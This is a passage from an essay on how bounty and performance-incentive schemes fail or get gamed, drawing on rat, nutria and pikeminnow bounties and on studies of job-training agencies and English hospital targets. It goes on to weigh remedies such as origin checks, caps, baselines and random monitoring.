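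A detachable token is a worse predictor of failure than the Hanoi story suggests. Louisiana pays for one without its scheme failing, while the gas plants had to destroy measured quantities of real gas and still had a reason to produce more of it. Every bounty in the table lacks a baseline, so the lack of one doesn't predict which will fail. How much people were already doing without the reward does matter. Hunters at Fort Benning had already been killing about as many pigs without payment as they did under the bounty. In Louisiana, trappers took only 24,683 nutria in the season before the bounty. If they would have taken as many in 2024–25 without it, the state spent about $148,000, or 7 per cent of its rewards, on nutria it would have been rid of anyway.

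Measuring the goal helps only if the designer acts on the result. Researchers at Fort Benning had evidence by early 2008 that pigs were not declining, but the bounty ran for three years. Louisiana responded to several bad seasons by raising the payment from $5 to $6, and the catch went up.

Seven cases are far too few to give each sign a weight, and warning signs are easy to see once you know how a scheme ended. The table is therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting how likely a new bounty is to fail.

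### Why stories cannot give a failure rate

Adding more famous cases would not help much, because people retell failures for their entertainment value. If 50 of 1,000 bounties failed, and writers retold 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes, failures would make up 80 per cent of the published stories but only 5 per cent of the bounties. If 500 had failed, writers could still have retold 40 failures and 10 successes, so a reader could not tell from the mix of stories whether 5 or 50 per cent of the bounties had failed.

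The evidence for the successes is biased too. The agencies that run the pikeminnow and nutria programmes also write the reports on them, and a bounty that has lasted for decades is more likely than most to have worked. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a list of bounties compiled without regard to results, such as every bounty that American states were paying in a given year.

Another approach is to study everyone who works under a single rule. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied American job-training agencies this way. The agencies could win bonuses based partly on how many trainees had a job on the day the agency officially closed their case. The agency could choose any day within about 90 days of the end of training.

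Suppose 60 of 100 trainees have jobs when their training ends. The agency closes those 60 cases at once, before anyone can lose a job. It keeps the other 40 open and closes each one as soon as the trainee finds work. If 15 of them find work within the 90 days, the agency reports 75 per cent in work, even if no more than 65 had jobs on any one day. Courty and Marschke found that agencies timed their reports in much this way. They also concluded that the practice made the training itself less effective.

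Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined a much harsher regime in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). In the early 2000s, the English health service published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and managers who missed important targets could lose their jobs. Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

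There was also plenty of gaming and some fraud. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit started only when they came in. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards it. As a result, 25 people lost their sight over two years. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real.

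Carol Propper and colleagues later made some progress on that. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), they compared waiting times for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland, which did not punish managers in the same way. They found that the English regime cut long waits, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or discharged patients in worse health. This does not excuse what happened at the eye hospital. But it means that a scheme can involve serious gaming and still do more good than harm, which stories of gaming in English hospitals could not have shown.

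Bevan and Hood distinguish people who reject the goal and cheat from "reactive gamers", who share the designer's goal but will manipulate the figures if they have a reason and an opportunity. For example, a doctor may care about patients and still keep an ambulance waiting. Recruiting people who believe in the goal is therefore not enough to prevent gaming.

### Repairs to the token and the origin

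The obvious response to the tailless rats is to ask for the whole animal and then mark or destroy it, as Copenhagen and the Columbia programme do. But whole animals take more work to handle, which is why Hanoi stopped asking for corpses. The Columbia programme has to ice its fish, truck them to cold storage and send them to rendering plants. Asking for whole carcasses also doesn't stop people from farming the animals, so it is worth the trouble only where people are likely to skip the killing.

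Origin checks deal with farming and smuggling, but they need staff. The Columbia programme had 21 stations in 2025. In 2005 anglers caught 241,000 fish, which would have earned them $1 million to $1.9 million at $4 to $8 each. That would have left about half or more of a $3.8 million budget for everything else, including checks, tagging and research.

Such rules can also put off honest people. Some stations on the Columbia open for only an hour and a half a day, and anglers who miss closing time get nothing. Very few qualifying fish seem to go unrewarded as a result. Anglers did not return to the station on more than a quarter of the days they registered to fish in 2025, but a telephone survey suggested that they caught only about 134 qualifying pikeminnow on the days they did not return. The survey could not count people whom the rules had put off registering.

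### Caps and baselines

A cap on total rewards limits how much a designer can lose, however people collect them. In 2024 the pikeminnow season ended five days early because anglers had used up the $1.7 million reward fund (Northern Pikeminnow Sport-Reward Program, 2024). It was the programme's first early closure, according to The Spokesman-Review. Anglers had also met the target for the share of fish caught by then, so the closure probably did little harm. A cap works much less well when people farm the animals for the reward, because the farmers can empty the fund before honest hunters are paid. This may have happened with Nebraska's wolf bounty.

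A limit on each person's earnings would make large farms less profitable. On the Columbia, it would also restrict the twenty anglers who catch more than half of the fish. The programme instead pays its best anglers more per fish, which is reasonable because it checks every catch in person but would be reckless in a scheme that bought tails from strangers.

Paying only for results above a baseline avoids rewarding people for what they already do. But once people know that today's results will set tomorrow's baseline, they have a reason to manipulate those results. The chemical plants could gain from a high baseline, because it set the maximum they could claim. If the state paid a trapper only for exceeding last year's catch, the trapper would want a low baseline and might deliberately catch fewer animals in a good year. The safest baseline uses records from before anyone had heard of the reward,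 but those records gradually go out of date, and newcomers have none.

### Paying for results across an area

A designer can avoid counting tokens by paying for the state of a whole area. Louisiana could pay landowners for each acre of healthy marsh. This would reward fencing or any other method that worked, and it would give nobody a reason to farm nutria. Landowners would also have a direct interest in preventing smuggling and releases.

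But the helicopter survey covers only about a quarter of the marsh, so crews would have to fly nearly four times as far to inspect every property. Payments would also depend on luck, since a hurricane can ruin a marsh that has no nutria in it. And if many small landowners shared one payment, the free-rider problem would return.

Some encouraging evidence comes from a programme with the opposite aim. Sweden pays reindeer-herding communities for each wolverine litter that officials record on their land, instead of compensating them for the reindeer that wolverines kill. Jens Persson and colleagues reported in *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery* (2015) that recorded litters had more than doubled in about a decade. The communities are small and control large areas, which makes free-riding less of a problem.

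### Judgement, favouritism and secrecy

A designer can also let staff refuse suspicious claims. Oregon's rules allow staff to refuse payment if they judge that an angler has broken one of the stated conditions. This discretion is narrower than Aristotle's equity. Staff may decide whether a fish is fresh or whether the angler caught it that day, but the rules do not tell them to refuse a valid fish on the grounds that paying for it would be bad for salmon.

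The main objection to such discretion is favouritism. When one angler can earn $159,310 in a season, a technician's opinion about freshness is worth money. In *Favoritism in Organizations* (1996), the economists Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel modelled supervisors who like to reward their favourites. They found that a firm should give supervisors' opinions less weight in pay decisions, even though those opinions contain useful information. A second opinion and a right of appeal would reduce the problem, but appeals are impractical when the reward is two cents a rat. Discretion makes most sense when claims are large and few, and when staff decide a question of fact that somebody else can check.

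Changing the rule quickly, as New York did after the Utica buyback, is often better than stretching it case by case, because the new rule applies to everyone. Quick changes are hard on people who have bought equipment in good faith, so a designer should announce at the start that the terms are provisional and when they will next be reviewed.

A designer can also avoid telling people exactly what will count. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier for him. If he does not know which task will earn more, he has a reason to spread his effort between them.

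For example, suppose a city wants people to hunt rats in both the docks and the sewers. A catcher can get 100 rats a week from the docks alone, or 49 from each place if he divides his time. If the city pays a cent a rat, he stays at the docks. Now suppose the city announces that it will toss a coin at the end of the week to choose one of the places, then pay two cents for each rat caught there and nothing for the rest. If he stays at the docks, he gets either $2 or nothing. If he divides his time, he is sure of 98 cents. Someone who needs the money will probably divide his time, even though staying at the docks pays two cents more on average.

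The example also shows when the method fails. A catcher who does not mind risk will stay at the docks. So will many others if the sewers are so unpleasant that dividing their time yields only 60 rats. Ederer and colleagues likewise found that hiding the weights works best when the worker dislikes risk and only slightly prefers one task, and when the employer badly needs both done. People may also demand higher pay to put up with the uncertainty. Hiding the weights would not stop tail-cutting either.

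Unpredictable checks burden honest people less than secret criteria do. Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in monitoring. Some hospitals in England knew which week would count towards their emergency-department figures, so they brought in extra staff and cancelled operations that week. If the health service had picked the week at random afterwards, everyone would still have known the four-hour target, but hospitals would have had to meet it all year.
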